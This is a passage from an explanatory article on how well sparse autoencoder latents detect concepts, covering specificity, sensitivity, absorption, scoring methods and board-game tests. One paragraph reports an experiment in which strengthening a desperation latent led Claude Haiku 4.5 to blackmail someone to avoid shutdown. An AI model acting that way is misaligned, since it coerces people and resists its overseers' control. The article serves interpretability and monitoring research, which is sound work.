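A threshold does not settle the matter, because specificity also falls when the concept is rarer, as it did for the nerve-agent latent. Let s be the latent's sensitivity, f its false positive rate (the share of texts without the concept on which it fires), and p the share of texts that contain the concept. Then

$$P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent fires}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

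Take a latent with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Texts with the concept | Correct firings per million texts | False firings per million texts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |

Every row describes the same latent. The number of false firings hardly changes, but the number of correct firings falls as the concept becomes rarer.

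The same calculation works for the Arabic latent. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens and 81% of the latent's firings are correct, so the latent must be about 3,300 times as likely to fire on an Arabic token as on any other. At that ratio, specificity would be about 98% if Arabic were ten times as common and about 30% if it were a tenth as common.

Templeton and colleagues took the firings for their four latents from the SAE's training text. That text included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so the results may not carry over to such conversations. It would help if researchers also reported s and f, or at least the ratio s/f, which does not depend on how common the concept is. Even this ratio can change if the new texts contain more near misses. For example, a latent for nerve agents will probably fire wrongly more often on pesticide manuals than on recipes.

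### Scoring the description

Grading 1,000 firings each for millions of latents would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced simulation, an early method for scoring descriptions automatically. A language model reads a latent's description and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents this way with an open Llama model would cost at least $3,600, compared with about $600 for a simpler test.

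In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, described a simpler test called detection. A language model reads a latent's description and a mixture of passages, then predicts which passages the latent fires on. For each latent, EleutherAI used 50 passages on which the latent fired, five from each tenth of its range of firings, and 20 random passages on which it did not. In a variant called fuzzing, the researchers highlight some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether they are the ones the latent fires on. Fuzzing can catch a description that fits the general topic but not the exact words, and detection can catch one that gets the words right but the context wrong.

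EleutherAI evaluated each description by its precision and recall, and these words are easy to misread. Its example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a text, 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't", and the latent fires on exactly those 100 occurrences. Here is how two imperfect descriptions would do:

| Description | Recall: share of firings that fit the description | Precision: share of fitting cases on which the latent fires |
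|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100% | 10% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% |

Here the description is the prediction and the latent's firing is the truth, whereas a test of the latent reverses these roles. The description's recall is therefore the latent's specificity for the concept described, and its precision is the latent's sensitivity to that concept. Neither measures dictionary recall, because every description belongs to a latent that the SAE has already found.

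The table also shows that a vague description can easily get a high specificity. "The word 'stop'" fits every firing, and so would "English text". A judge therefore also needs passages on which the latent does not fire, but random ones are usually too easy to reject. Few random passages contain "stop", so they would rarely expose the description as too broad. EleutherAI recognised this weakness and tried passages that activate similar latents instead.

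The score also depends on the mix of passages. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses 14 passages per latent: the two with the strongest firings, two from a draw that favours stronger firings, and ten chosen at random. The score is the share of passages the judge labels correctly. If the latent fires on none of the random passages, a judge who always answered "no" would score 71%, and one who recognised only the two strongest firings would score 86%. EleutherAI avoided this by averaging the accuracy on firing passages with the accuracy on silent ones, so that always answering "no" scores 50%.

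One might instead weight the passages by how often each kind occurs in real text. Bricken and colleagues tried this, but rare concepts were again a problem. Their latents typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to passages where the latent did not fire. A description that wrongly predicted even a few firings on those passages scored very low, and many latents had scores near zero.

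### How reliable the scores are

Human judges broadly agree with the automated ones. Paulo and colleagues had people grade 81 descriptions against 700 passages. The rank correlation with these grades, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. For the odd-one-out game, Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between people and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

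A score that agrees fairly well with human judgement on average can still change whenever someone repeats the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents from each of two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the body of text, the random draw of activating passages, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did, for every scoring method and both models.

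Purity, which measures whether a latent's high activations are exclusive to its concept, was the closest of their methods to specificity. The random draw of passages accounted for 67% of the variance in purity for one model and 62% for the other. Detection was the most stable method overall, but its ten best latents in one draw did not reliably overlap with its ten best in another. Fuzzing scores, which had agreed best with people's judgments in the earlier study, changed substantially when the researchers only reworded the descriptions.

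Scores averaged over many latents were much steadier than the scores of individual latents. For the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different bodies of text. Averages are therefore more trustworthy than any one latent's score. People doing safety work often want to rely on a particular latent, and they would have to score it on many passages and several independent draws.

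The choice of latents can also change the average. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the odd-one-out game on SAEs for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Of 141 latents from the lower and middle part of the frequency range, 61 scored significantly above chance. Almost none of the latents that fired more often had a clear meaning. A claim that "43% of latents are interpretable" would therefore be true only of the frequency range the researchers chose.

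### What activating texts leave out

Even a reliable score based on activating texts may not show how a latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model produce words about reputation, although the texts on which it fired had no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Other latents have clear and similar descriptions but different effects.

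In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both fired on the word "green" in a question about the colour of grass. The texts that activated them most strongly were similar, as were the words they directly made more likely. When the researchers suppressed the first latent, the model answered "Red" instead of "Green", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second latent fed into later latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this latent, the model gave the code for blue.

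To see how common the problem was, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, suppressing exactly one latent changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the top activating texts. Adding the later latents that each one feeds into improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each one directly promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also chose latents that looked alike, so the activating texts may be more informative in ordinary cases.

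The same problem arose in a safety test. The researchers had several latents related to desperation and a scenario in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, but normally refused. Strengthening one of the latents made it blackmail someone, while strengthening any of the others did not. The latent that led to blackmail was connected to later latents about acting out of desperation, and the others were connected to latents about discussing desperation. An auditor who had only the texts that activated the latents could have given them all the same label and monitored the wrong one.

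## Measuring how often a latent fires when its concept is present

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because researchers first have to collect texts that contain the concept without using the latent to find them. If they looked for neuroscience only among the texts on which a neuroscience latent fires, its measured sensitivity would always be 100%.

The texts also have to be a representative sample of the ways the concept comes up. A latent might fire on every neuroscience textbook but never on a patient's description of a stroke, and testing it only on textbooks would miss this. For most concepts, a person or a language model has to decide which texts contain the concept.

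A judge's mistakes matter more when the concept is rare. Suppose one snippet in 10,000 is about the concept and a judge reads 160,000 snippets, so about 16 are relevant. If the judge recognises all of these but also wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the rest, about half of the accepted snippets are irrelevant. A latent that fired exactly when it should would then appear to have a sensitivity of only about 50%.

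### Filtering real text

In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson at Anthropic tested the four latents that Templeton and colleagues had showcased: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They used Claude to pick out relevant passages from real text. Claude could also have written examples, but it would have had to think of all the ways a concept might come up, and in the right proportions. Their procedure had three steps:

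1. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. It wrote down its reasoning about each snippet and then rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10, considering how often the text mentioned the concept and how central it was.
2. The researchers kept the snippets with a rating of 9 or 10.
3. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet on each of these snippets, within a longer passage of 2,048 tokens, and recorded whether the latent fired on any token in the snippet.

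Different versions of Claude mostly gave similar ratings, and the researchers' own spot checks agreed with them.

The filter found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to be useful. The other three latents did not fire on most of the relevant snippets, even though firing on any one of the 128 tokens would have counted. The brain sciences latent did not fire on a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The transit latent did not fire on a forum question about how to build tunnels, although it fires strongly on some mentions of them.

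Some of the misses are debatable. The tourist attractions latent did not fire on a film narration about the temple of Angkor Wat, which Claude had rated 9 while noting that the text did not explicitly discuss tourism. A stricter judge might have excluded that snippet, which would have made the latent's measured sensitivity slightly higher.

The researchers also checked every other latent in the dictionary on the same snippets. The showcased latents ranked within the top 0.1% to 10% by sensitivity, but were far from the most sensitive. For tourist attractions, a latent that responds to their history fired in every snippet rated 9 or above. The most sensitive latent for brain sciences seemed to respond to the methods of studies on human subjects, whether or not they were about the brain. The researchers could not interpret the most sensitive latent for transit. Ranking by sensitivity alone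 favours latents that fire on many things, since a latent that fired on every text would come first for every concept.

### Imitating a latent's own examples

Tian and colleagues wanted a test that they could run on thousands of latents without first describing any of them. A description can be wrong, and then a test may blame the latent for a mistake in its label. They therefore had a language model imitate the texts on which a latent fires:

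1. From 2 million tokens of text, they collected 15 short passages on which the latent fired. Ten were its strongest firings, and they drew the other five at random in a way that favoured stronger ones.
2. They showed these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new texts that shared whatever the examples had in common and varied only in the ways the examples varied.
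3. They ran the original model on ten of the new texts.
4. The share of these texts on which the latent fired was its sensitivity score.

When the researchers added an automatically written description to the prompt, the latent fired less often on the new texts. They suspected that some of the descriptions were too general.

The researchers tested only latents that fired often enough to provide 15 examples and that still fired on at least 90% of those examples after they cut each passage to ten tokens on either side of the firing. The second requirement excluded latents that might have failed the test because they needed more context. Of 10,000 latents sampled from an SAE with a width of 1 million, 2,061 met both requirements.

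Most of the 2,061 latents scored well on sensitivity. Among the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The 82 are only about 6% of that group, though Tian and colleagues call them "many" interpretable latents with poor sensitivity. Across all 2,061, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a high interpretability score is a poor guide to how much a latent misses.

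A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations. To check, the researchers asked people to compare new texts with a latent's real examples, without telling them where the new texts came from. The judges called 79% of 62 imitations on which the latent had failed to fire "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They called only one of the imitations unrelated, and rated all 16 texts written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated.

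The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference in quality, but they make it unlikely that bad imitations explain most of the failures. Eight latents with high interpretability scores never fired on their imitations. For three of them, the reason may be that the new passages began with the crucial words, with no context before them. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so its score can easily be off by 10 or 15 percentage points.

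### Why the results differ so much

The showcased Claude latents failed to fire on most of the relevant text, while the typical latent in the later study fired on nearly all of it. The results differ mainly because the two studies tested different concepts. Turner, Jermyn and Batson started with a concept described in a person's words and measured how much of the matching text the latent fired on. Tian and colleagues tested whether a latent fires reliably on the pattern in its own examples, which may be much narrower.

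In a hypothetical set of 1,000 snippets filtered for neuroscience, 300 are about experiments on memory. A latent labelled "neuroscience" fires on 270 of those 300 and on none of the other 700, so its sensitivity on the filtered text is 27%. If the latent's examples are all about memory experiments, imitations of them will be too, and its sensitivity on the imitations will be about 90%. Both figures are correct. If the label were "experiments on memory", both methods would give about 90%.

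A safety team that relies on the label needs the lower figure. Imitating the examples cannot reveal a kind of text that the latent always misses, because the examples never include it. If a nerve-agent latent fires only on English text, GPT-4.1-mini will write more English text, and the latent may get a perfect score.

The choice of latents also matters. Tian and colleagues filtered out rare latents and those that depend on a long context, which could well be less reliable than the ones they kept. The four Claude latents were hand-picked for their clear meanings, and one of their concepts was so rare that the filtering method failed. The studies also used different language models. The rules for counting a firing cannot explain the gap, since the study with the worse results counted a firing anywhere within 128 tokens.

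### The effect of width

Tian and colleagues also compared 29 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Mean sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and between 0.85 and 0.87 at 1 million. Latents in the widest SAEs therefore failed to fire on roughly 14% of imitations, compared with roughly 7% at the smaller width.

The decline remained when the researchers weighted the latents so that every SAE had the same mix of common and uncommon ones. The filter for shortened passages removed 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest, so the averages for wide SAEs cover a smaller share of their latents. If the excluded latents are less sensitive than the rest, the true decline is steeper.

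At any given width, sensitivity rose slightly with L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the opposite with a third kind of test. They took texts on which a latent fired, paraphrased them, and checked whether the latent still fired. Their SAEs were of the TopK type, in which only the k highest-scoring latents can fire, and they trained them on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of k. These are the average sensitivities of what they called rare latents, which fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs:

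| Setting varied | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents allowed to fire (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Here width made almost no difference, and allowing more latents to fire made rare ones less reliable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition at the cutoff. With a large k, the last latents selected have very similar scores, so a small change in wording can push one out even if the text still contains its concept. The latents nearest the cutoff stopped firing after 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. An extra training term that keeps active latents ahead of their competitors raised the sensitivity of rare latents on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555.

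These results do not contradict those from Gemma Scope, because the SAEs and the tests differed. The GPT-2 SAEs were much narrower, and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design gives each latent its own threshold, so whether a latent fires does not depend on how strongly the others activate. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before testing it, whereas a latent normally fires on single tokens. When they held k at 64 on a larger Gemma model and quadrupled the width, sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. Greater width therefore probably lowers sensitivity somewhat, but the effect of L0 seems to depend on the type of SAE and on the test.

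### Absorption

Sometimes a latent doesn't fire when its concept is present because a more specific latent fires in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *A is for Absorption* while studying the first letter of a word. Fair examples of this concept are easy to collect because a program can label every word without error. The language model, Gemma 2 2B, can usually name the letter, so the information must be somewhere in its activations.

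For each of the 26 letters, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen concept in activation vectors. They looked for the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe. No SAE did as well as the probes. Latent 6510, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

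Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", did fire on that word. Its direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction. That part was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much. Setting latent 1085 to zero made the model much less confident that "short" begins with S. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085 had absorbed the more general "starts with S" concept, at least for this word.

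The training loss rewards this. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", at right angles to each other and each of length one. The activation vector for "short" is then a + b. An SAE can rebuild it perfectly in at least two ways:

| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | direction a, fires at 1 | direction b, fires at 1 | 2 |
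| Full absorption | direction a, silent | direction a + b, fires at 1 | 1 |

Absorption can also be partial. If the "short" latent has the direction b + δa, for some δ between 0 and 1, the general latent only needs to fire at 1 − δ:

$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b + \delta a) = a + b$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total strength is 2 − δ, so a penalty on strength pushes δ towards 1. Chanin and colleagues proved this for a penalty that ignores the lengths of the directions. Templeton and colleagues used a penalty that accounts for the lengths, and with it the penalty on "short" still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

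The researchers also trained a small SAE on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature (the specific one) occur only together with another (the general one) that was five times as common. The general feature's latent did not fire when the specific feature was present, which was a fifth of the times it should have fired. Its sensitivity was therefore 80%, but its specificity was still perfect, so a test that looked only at its firings would have missed the problem.

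To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. They counted absorption only if one other latent contained some of the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This rule probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which absorption is spread across several latents or the main latent still fires weakly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and more of it in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active latents.

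Any general concept with specific cases provides the same incentive as first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the test to families of concepts as well as letters. For a safety team, the pattern of the misses may matter more than their number. If a separate latent has taken over "sarin" from a latent for chemical weapons, the general latent may not fire on any text about sarin, even if its average sensitivity is 95%.

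Absorption probably explains only part of why sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. *SAEBench* found that absorption gets worse with width in most SAE designs but not in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries. Yet Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs too.

### Raising the threshold

Researchers can also lower a latent's sensitivity themselves, by ignoring its weak firings. Take the imaginary latent that fired 1,000 times with strengths between 0 and 8, and suppose that 500 texts contain its concept. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity and is high only if both are:

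$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

| Count firings above | Firings | Correct firings | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 368 | 37% | 74% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 200 | 168 | 84% | 34% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 80 | 78 | 98% | 16% | 0.27 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 6% | 0.11 |

Each higher threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. The first two rows have almost the same F1 score, but someone who has to read every alert might prefer a threshold of 2, while someone who can filter out false alarms another way might prefer 0. No threshold would recover the 132 texts on which the latent never fires.

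Reporting specificity above one threshold and sensitivity above another can make a latent look better than it is. For example, this table includes a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 74%, but no single threshold gives both.

Partial absorption is another reason to be careful with weak firings. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial examples, the strength of the general feature varied. The latent for that feature fired at 1.00 when the feature occurred alone and at 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the weaker firing as noise, although it was correct.

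An SAE's sparsity has a similar effect to a threshold. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma Scope SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter latents with high specificity and low sensitivity, while those with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. Because both specificity and sensitivity could be extreme, they used F1 as their main score.

The sensitivity figure also depends on how relevant a text must be to count. The latent for the history of tourist attractions fired in every snippet that Claude rated 9 or above, but not in every snippet when the Anthropic researchers lowered the cutoff.

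### Scoring several latents together

If several latents share a concept, a researcher can score them as one detector that fires whenever any of them does. The latent with the next-best individual score is often not the most useful one to add, because it may fire on the same texts as the latents already in the detector.

Suppose that 100 texts contain a concept. Latent A fires on 50 of them, latent B on 40 of the same 50, and latent C on 30, of which A misses 25. Each also fires on a few unrelated texts, with no overlap between latents:

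| Detector | Relevant texts caught | False alarms | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | 91% | 50% | 0.65 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 95% | 40% | 0.56 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 86% | 30% | 0.44 |
| A or B | 50 | 7 | 88% | 50% | 0.64 |
| A or C | 75 | 10 | 88% | 75% | 0.81 |

B is better than C on its own, but adding B to A only brings more false alarms. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, automated the search for latents like C. Their program picks the latent that best matches the concept, sets aside the examples on which it fires, and then picks the latent that best matches the concept on the remaining examples. It stops when adding another latent would no longer improve the group's F1 score. On SAEs for image models, groups of up to three latents consistently matched concepts that people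 had labelled in photographs better than the best single latent did, but still much worse than linear probes did.

A wider dictionary offers more candidates, so some will match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score the same search achieves on an SAE with random weights. They also edited photographs to change one attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and checked whether the matching group of latents responded. For TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs, the matching score rose with width up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller width and then fell sharply. Presumably, some groups in the wider SAEs had matched things that tend to occur with the attribute rather than the attribute itself.

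Counting a group of latents as firing when any member fires suits a concept that has been split into kinds, each with its own latent. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This rule would not work for the latents "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", because they specify New York City only when both fire.

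A k-sparse probe is a more flexible linear probe that can use only k latents and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. For the letter L, Chanin and colleagues found that a second latent raised the probe's F1 score by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. For N, even the second latent added less than 0.01.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran two versions of this test on a Gemma Scope SAE with a width of 65,000. Using five latents instead of one raised average accuracy from 0.763 to 0.800 in the version with 113 datasets and from 0.722 to 0.852 in the version with five datasets. Both gains are well above the random variation between runs. Accuracy counts both misses and false alarms as errors, so these figures do not show how much of the gain was in sensitivity.

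A small group of latents can recover a concept that has split into two or three parts, but it helps much less with absorption. Suppose that 1,000 words start with S and 200 of them have their own latents, which have absorbed the concept. The main latent fires on the other 800, so its sensitivity is 80%. Adding the latent for "short" raises this to 80.1%. A search that requires a noticeable improvement at each step would stop there and leave out the other 199 latents, although the group would need all 200 to catch every word.

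Turner, Jermyn and Batson had a similar difficulty with Claude. They found a latent that fired near the word "brain", often where the showcased brain sciences latent did not fire. For each concept, they examined the 50 latents that responded to the most snippets and found that different latents covered different kinds of snippet. The latents they could interpret still did not account for all the clear instances. Many narrow latents might cover the rest, or the dictionary might have no latent for some of the information Claude encodes about the subject.

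## Testing recall where the true features are known

Nobody can say how much of Claude's knowledge about the brain has a latent, because nobody has a list of the features Claude represents. Some researchers therefore use simpler systems whose features they can list, either a small model that plays a board game or artificially generated activation vectors. They train an SAE in the usual way and measure its dictionary recall by counting how many of the known features it finds.

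### Nine features out of 180

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. OthelloGPT is a small language model that takes a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Its input never includes the board, but linear probes can read the state of each square from its activation vectors, so the model seems to represent the board. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, Huben (2024) trained his own copy of this model to test whether an SAE would find features he had chosen beforehand.

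For the player about to move, each square is empty, holds one of the player's own discs, or holds one of the opponent's. That makes 64 × 3 = 192 features. Huben first used probes to check whether the model represents them. He measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random board with the feature than to a random board without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All but 12 features had an AUROC above 0.9, and those 12 belonged to the four central squares, which already hold discs when the game begins. This left 180 features.

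Huben then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the same layer and counted a feature as found if some latent had an AUROC above 0.9. The SAE found nine features, or 5%, and all nine latents showed only whether a square was empty. This is easy to work out, because a square is filled when its move appears in the list. The best latent for the colour of a disc reached an AUROC of 0.86, and it responded to a corner, where discs can never be flipped.

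Huben later worried that luck might decide which features an SAE finds, but luck seems to have played a small part in Othello. The ten SAEs he trained from different random starting points kept finding the same simple features, near the centre of the board and in the corners.

Some of the failures came from how Huben trained the SAE. After readers suggested using an earlier layer and giving the encoder and decoder separate weights, he raised the count to 33 of 180, or 18%. His copy of OthelloGPT was also much less accurate than the original, with an error rate of 5% on legal moves compared with 0.01%. However, another team told him they had found very similar results with the original model.

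### Whether the list is fair

Joseph Bloom, who develops software for training SAEs, objected in the comments that "you don't get to pick the ontology". The model may not divide the board into single squares, and even if it does, the sparsity penalty may favour latents for combinations. An SAE might learn one latent for a disc on a square with a certain neighbour and another for the same disc without that neighbour, rather than a single latent for the disc. Huben had found a latent of roughly this kind, which fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when E2 to E6 were. This latent is easy to understand, but it matches nothing on the list of 180.

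Huben accepted the point and said it was part of what interested him. Even if a model has features that people would understand, and an SAE finds latents that people can understand, the latents may not capture those features.

A researcher who had studied similar models commented that board features mostly affected the output in the middle layers, although probes grew more accurate in later ones. A probe can therefore detect a feature in a layer where the model has largely stopped using it. The SAE may have missed some of the 180 features because they no longer mattered much at that layer, and Huben's best results did come from earlier layers.

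### Single latents and groups of latents

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and more than 500 on a chess model of the same design, trained on 16 million human games. They listed 768 board properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. They scored each SAE in two ways.

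The first score, coverage, takes the highest F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property, at the best of several thresholds, and averages these scores over all properties. The second, board reconstruction, can use several latents for each property. The researchers used 1,000 games to identify every latent with a specificity of at least 95% for some property, however low its sensitivity. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents fired, and calculated the F1 score for the whole board.

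Suppose that a white knight stands on F3 in 1,000 positions. Four latents each fire on a different 250 of these positions, and each is right 95% of the times it fires. The best single latent has an F1 score of only 0.40, but the four together score 0.97. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post about the study, Karvonen (2024) explained why the team had allowed for this. Chess experts remember realistic positions much better than random ones, which suggests that they store patterns of pieces, and a model might do the same. For example, one latent in the chess SAE had a specificity of 98% for a white knight on F3. When it fired above half its maximum strength, it also had a specificity of 98% for a black bishop on G4.

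Here are the best scores that any SAE achieved, compared with linear probes and with SAEs trained on a model with random weights:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

So most of the information about the board is in the dictionary, but it is usually spread over several latents. This is a much better result for SAEs than nine out of 180, but the researchers needed labels for every property to find out which latents to combine. A safety team could do the same for a danger it already has examples of, but it could also use those examples to train a probe.

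Karvonen and colleagues also tested properties that matter for chess strategy. Here are the F1 scores for six of them:

| Property | Linear probe | Best latent | Best latent, random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
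| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The SAE may not be the cause of the low scores for forks and pins. The probes also did poorly on forks and pins, so the model may not represent them as directions, or at all. The SAE did well at finding "en passant" even though it is rare.

A high score can be misleading too. A latent in a random model scored 0.93 for "still has a queen", probably because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on and the latent distinguished early moves from late ones. The score of 0.54 for "can give check" is hardly better than the random model's 0.52. A latent that fired on every position would also score 0.52 if the property were present in 35% of them. The researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares from the board scores for a similar reason. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains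 very little information about the board, scored 0.52 for reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

The highest possible coverage is unclear. Karvonen noted that an SAE could capture the model's features faithfully and still score well below 1 if the model does not represent the board square by square. He had some evidence that the model tracks the board. Probes recover more than 99% of it, changing the activations along the probes' directions changes the model's moves accordingly, and there are far too many possible games to memorise. But this evidence cannot show that the model has one feature per square. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) later compared SAEs with probes on OthelloGPT and concluded that SAEs give a better view of features made up of several parts, whereas probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification.

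### Testing the list before the SAE

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a way to check whether a list of attributes suits the model. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early open language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their list had three attributes: the name that is the answer, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

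They used these labels to build what they call a supervised dictionary. For each value of an attribute, such as "the answer is Mary", they averaged the activation vectors of all sentences with that value and subtracted the average over all sentences. An activation vector is then approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors:

$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

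They subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Anna" to make the model behave as if the answer were "Anna". For comparison, they replaced the whole activation vector with one from a sentence where the answer really was "Anna". The two methods led to the same prediction in more than 80% of the edits they tried. The model therefore uses something close to the attributes on the list, so an SAE that cannot make the same edits has missed something the model uses.

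For each sentence in the test, a program looked for a few latents to remove or add that would bring the activation vector as close as possible to the desired one. No latent had to match an attribute, so an SAE that divided the task up in an unexpected way could still pass. SAEs trained only on sentences of this type made it possible to change the order of the names by editing up to six latents, and to change the answer slightly. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more edits to have a clear effect. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better ones might need fewer edits.

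In one part of the model, the answer and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned latents for many of the answers and few of the repeated names. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the vectors for the answers, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names. So an SAE can miss a feature that affects the model's output because another feature in the same part of the model has a slightly longer vector.

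### Recovering 3,200 known directions

Even a good supervised dictionary is only a reconstruction of what the model does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this uncertainty by generating their own activation vectors. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a feature. To make an activation vector, they switched on about 20 features at random, gave each a random strength and added them up.

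They did this in two versions. In the first, every feature was equally common and appeared in 0.625% of the vectors. In the second, which is more realistic, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. They trained four types of SAE on each version: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set the average number active to 20, but someone working with a real language model would not know the right value for either setting.

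To decide whether an SAE had found a feature, they compared the feature's direction f with the decoder direction d of every latent and took the best match:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = \max_j \frac{f \cdot d_j}{\|f\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

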